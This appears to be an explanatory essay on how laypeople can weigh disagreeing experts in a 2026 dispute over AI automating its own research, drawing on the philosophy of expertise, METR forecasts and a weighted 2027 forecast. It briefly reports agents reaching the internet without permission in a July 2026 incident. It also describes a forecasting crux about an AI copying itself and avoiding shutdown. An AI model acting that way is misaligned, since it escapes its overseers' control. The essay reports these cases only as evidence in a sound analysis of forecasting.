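4. **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for.
5. **Track record.** In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe can check.

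Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but admits that laypeople often can't find them.

Other philosophers are more pessimistic. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) casts doubt on whether rating the experts reliably leads to better judgments. These are good reasons not to pick one expert and believe everything they say. But readers of the AI dispute are better placed than Goldman's novice. Many of the data are public and the arithmetic is fairly simple, so readers can check part of the argument themselves and rely on the experts only for the rest.

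### When agreement adds nothing

Suppose an expert, X, accepts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Learning that X accepts it should double the odds that it is true. If a second expert, Y, accepts it too, the total change in the odds is

P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)

If Y is just as reliable and works independently, the second ratio is also 2, and the odds rise fourfold. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that the ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only some of the time, as long as Y agrees equally often whether X is right or wrong. If Y checks X's reasoning and agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the second ratio is 1.5.

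Many people who expect rapid progress rely on METR's chart. If the chart is misleading, they are all wrong together, so another person who extends the same line adds almost no evidence. Nguyen and Fithian add more, because they reanalysed the data with a different formula and could have found that the pattern disappeared. Forecasts made with different methods can also rely on the same data. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's chart of the research that Claude leads and finds that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of 2027, in line with other methods. If those methods also start from Anthropic's data, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

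Sceptics also borrow from one another. The commentator Richard Hanania cites an article by Naam when he claims that the charts can mislead, so his agreement adds little to Naam's argument. Kapoor's doubts count separately, since they come partly from his own tests of agents.

### How far to move when experts disagree

The philosophical debate on peer disagreement concerns people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally reliable in the past, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Neither can dismiss the other's answer just because they got a different one.

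Adam Elga defends a general version of this in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that people should decide how likely each side is to be right before they work through the disputed question, and keep to those weights when they learn of the disagreement. Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that this ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%. Under equal weighting, both should move to 50%, even though the first peer judged the evidence correctly. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts, so the answer should stay closer to 20%.

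Elga also notes that in messy disputes people rarely regard their opponents as peers, because they disagree about many connected questions. Kokotajlo and Naam, for example, differ on what benchmarks measure and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and each can distrust the other for seeming wrong on those questions. A newcomer has no such history of disagreement with either, so the sensible starting point is midway between their views, adjusted for the experts' reliability and, as Kelly advises, for any evidence the newcomer can check.

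Weighting the experts requires their probabilities for the same event, because answers like "2027" and "never" can't be sensibly averaged. If one expert gives a 70% chance that AI will reach a one-month time horizon by December 2027 and another gives 10%, weighting them equally yields 40%.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The alarmed experts make different claims. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The last two statements are hard to judge as right or wrong, because "naively" leaves room for a different considered view and "reasonable chance"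 could mean 5% or 40%. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely a few years away.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from 28 September, is more cautious. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to GovAI's summary, automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who work on frontier AI today, which could compress years of progress into months or less. But Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the authors consider an explosion far from certain. They list limited compute, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs as possible obstacles.

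The sceptics don't all agree with one another either. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam expects very fast progress without a runaway loop. Marcus mainly doubts the models' reliability, and Kapoor mainly doubts their judgment. Hanania counts himself among those who see AI as a normal technology and trust market indicators more than people in the industry.

Their differences are of four kinds:

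| Kind | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI | The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report |
| Extrapolation | Whether the feedback loop will become strong enough to run away | The pace of new models in 2027 |
| Definitions | Whether a model "can do" a task if it succeeds half the time on a test | A stated success rate and set of tasks |
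| Stakes | How likely a disaster must be before governments should act | A decision about acceptable risk |

The two sides disagree less about facts than their headlines suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calls many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate" and accepts that their charts may be right about benchmarks. METR agrees that its tests are tidier than real work. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures, so outsiders on both sides are partly guessing about what caused Anthropic's speed-up.

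Most of the dispute is about extrapolation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the same split after a workshop in July 2025. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The September paper and Naam's essay conflict less than they seem to, because the paper is about how strong the feedback loop could become, while Naam estimates how strong it is now.

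The paper's dates are easier to compare with other forecasts. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that some tentative extrapolations in the paper show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Going from a 40-hour time horizon in December 2026 to a two-month horizon (334 working hours) takes about three doublings. Fitting them into 18 months requires a doubling time of just under six months, which is slower growth than METR's recent trend. The mid-2028 date is therefore cautious if success on METR's tasks carries over to research, but much too early if Naam is right that it doesn't.

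Some of the remaining conflict comes from differing definitions. Hanania's market indicators reflect expected profits, while METR's chart measures what models can do. Share prices combine the opinions of many people who have money at risk, but capabilities could grow exponentially while competition keeps profits low. Prices are also a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe after which nobody could collect on a correct bet.

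Even if the experts agreed on the odds of an intelligence explosion, they would still have to decide which precautions are worth taking. If the chance is 5%, a precaution that would prevent the explosion's harm is worth taking when that harm is more than 20 times the burden of the precaution. GovAI lists measures that impose a small burden, such as making companies report how much of their research AI does, and measures that impose a large one, such as a speed limit on capabilities. Someone who shares Naam's forecast could support the reporting and oppose the speed limit. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, argues that they have no conclusive arguments and that the possibility of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

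### Credentials and records

Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, who all co-wrote the September paper, have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yann LeCun, who shared Hinton and Bengio's award, thinks language models are a dead end. The paper has more prizewinners on its side, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the award recognises contributions to computing, which is different from forecasting how a technology will develop.

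The number of signatures is also a weak guide. The paper has more than 20 authors, but according to Stan it relies on Anthropic's figures for AI-written code and AI's share of research. Each additional author who has seen only these public figures adds little evidence. Pachocki and Clark add more because each can observe a different company from the inside.

Experts who expected rapid gains on tests have the better record so far, though largely because of a single surge in language models. Naam also has a good record, but in another field. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, credits him with foreseeing the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. This doesn't make Naam right about AI, but it shows that he doesn't habitually dismiss exponential trends. Nobody has a track record on the most important question, whether AI research can set off a runaway loop,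 because it has never happened.

### Interests on every side

When a company could benefit from reporting either fast or slow progress, its interests are a poor guide to which is true. Anthropic's planned share listing gives it a reason to make its progress look fast. But a frightening pace also invites regulation, which a company might want to avoid, or might welcome if the rules hurt smaller rivals more. OpenAI's report of a small increase in its pace is a little more credible because a larger increase would have impressed investors, but a small one could also have reassured regulators.

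METR can investigate AI companies only with their permission. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to its offices and researchers. One co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's new rules would require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. METR also acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Cotra and Christiano are married. People in such a small community may come to share assumptions without noticing, though none of this is evidence of dishonesty. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's financial interest.

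Independent forecasters and critics have reputations at stake. Kokotajlo is famous for *AI 2027*, so an intelligence explosion in 2027 would vindicate him. But he has also acted against his interests. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. Marcus has argued publicly for years that deep learning is hitting a wall, and Kapoor helped to develop the theory that AI is a normal technology, so changing their minds would hurt their reputations. Naam's newsletter asks for paid subscriptions, and the company Mechanize sponsored Hanania's post. Mechanize was advertising for engineers to help create "the most exciting technology of our time", so the sponsorship is unlikely to explain Hanania's scepticism.

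Every side has a motive, so a motive alone is no reason to dismiss anyone. A more useful question is what each side could leave out. Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's report, whereas Naam's critics can recalculate his figures from the data OpenAI published.

### A viral essay

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI software company, published the essay *Something Big Is Happening*, which drew tens of millions of views. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people took Covid-19 seriously. He wrote that AI now did the technical work of his job and that other office jobs would follow. He cited METR's chart and predicted that AI would work independently for days within a year, for weeks within two years and on month-long projects within three.

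Marcus called Shumer's essay hype. He objected that Shumer offered no data to show that AI could build complex software without errors, and that METR's chart covered software tasks at a 50% success rate. Both objections were right. Shumer also sells AI products, and in 2024 he announced a model with outstanding test scores that others couldn't reproduce. He later apologised.

Yet Shumer's first prediction came true early on METR's measure, where GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week by September. It came true because he was mostly repeating METR. Starting from the five hours he gave for Claude Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time yields about 16 hours after one year, 54 after two and 177 after three. His record is a good reason to doubt what he says about his own work, but not to doubt METR's chart. His successful prediction isn't independent evidence for the trend, and it doesn't test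 his claims about other office jobs.

### An experiment in changing minds

If experts disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the discussion among 22 people with opposing views on the danger from AI. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in the field, while the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

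Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly irreversible collapse by 2100, and the sceptics gave a 0.12% chance. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

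The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer to a top crux could be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

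The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that missing information can't explain the disagreement. If it did, so much exposure to new facts and opposing views would have changed more minds. Different expectations for the next few years explained only a little of the disagreement. The groups differed much more about what would happen after 2030 and about what counts as evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly. They found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

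The groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such outcomes might happen. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

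The study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary disagreements may be easier to resolve. It was also about catastrophe by 2100, whereas new data on the pace of AI arrive every few months. Some of those data are the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in the Hugging Face incident. It would be worth asking the same 22 people whether this changed their minds, although the incident wasn't the test in the crux.

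### A combined forecast for the end of 2027

Someone who can't choose between the experts can still give each view a weight and calculate what follows. Suppose the best model's 50% horizon is 40 hours in December 2026. This fits METR's figure of about a working week for Astra, and Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which *The Real World vs the Graphs* reproduces. (The two aren't fully independent, because converting Todd's index scores into hours relies on METR's earlier measurements.)

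| View | Weight | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every four months | 50% | 320 hours |
| It doubles every nine months | 30% | About 100 hours |
| It doesn't double again, because of a ceiling or a long pause | 20% | 40 hours |

The horizon passes 80 hours in the first two rows, so the probability of reaching that threshold is 50% + 30% = 80%. It passes 167 hours, a working month, only with four-month doubling, so the probability of reaching that threshold is 50%.

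Readers will choose different weights, so the next table adds one set for someone who mostly trusts the recent trend and another for someone who mostly expects a slowdown. The figures in brackets allow for uncertainty within each view, on the assumption that the measured horizon typically differs from the predicted one by a factor of two in either direction (a standard deviation of one doubling).

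| Weights for four months / nine months / no doubling | 80 hours | 167 hours | 334 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 80% (71%) | 50% (49%) | 0% (25%) |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 95% (88%) | 80% (70%) | 0% (39%) |
| 15 / 45 / 40 | 60% (49%) | 15% (24%) | 0% (9%) |

Without the allowance for error, the forecast for 80 hours depends only on the weight given to no further doubling, so the disagreement over whether the doubling time is four or nine months doesn't affect it. The forecast for 167 hours depends entirely on the weight given to a four-month doubling time, so it ranges from 15% to 80%.

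The zeros for 334 hours appear only because four-month doubling reaches 320 hours, just short of that threshold. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 400 hours and the first zero would become 50%. The forecast also leaves out the acceleration that Kokotajlo expects. If Anthropic's old pace doubled and stayed doubled, the doubling time would be 2.3 months and the horizon would reach about nine working months. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should give it its own weight, which would mainly raise the chances of reaching the highest thresholds.

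The outcome will be evidence about which weights are better. On the figures in brackets, a horizon above 167 hours would favour the trend-follower's weights over the slowdown weights by about three to one (70% against 24%). Passing 80 hours would favour the trend-follower's weights by less than two to one, because both readers thought it fairly likely. Failing to reach 80 hours would be stronger evidence, favouring the slowdown weights by about four to one (51% against 12%).

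Naam could accept any of these forecasts, because they concern METR's tasks and he doubts that success there carries over to real work. To test his view, the two sides need a second forecast, such as the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help. That share rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If its log-odds keep rising at the same rate, it will be about 87% in December 2027, and at half that rate it will be about 66%. If it is still below 50% by then while METR's horizon has passed a working month, Naam will have been right that the gap was growing. If it is above 80% on comparable tasks, the forecasters he criticises will have much better evidence that their charts describe real work.
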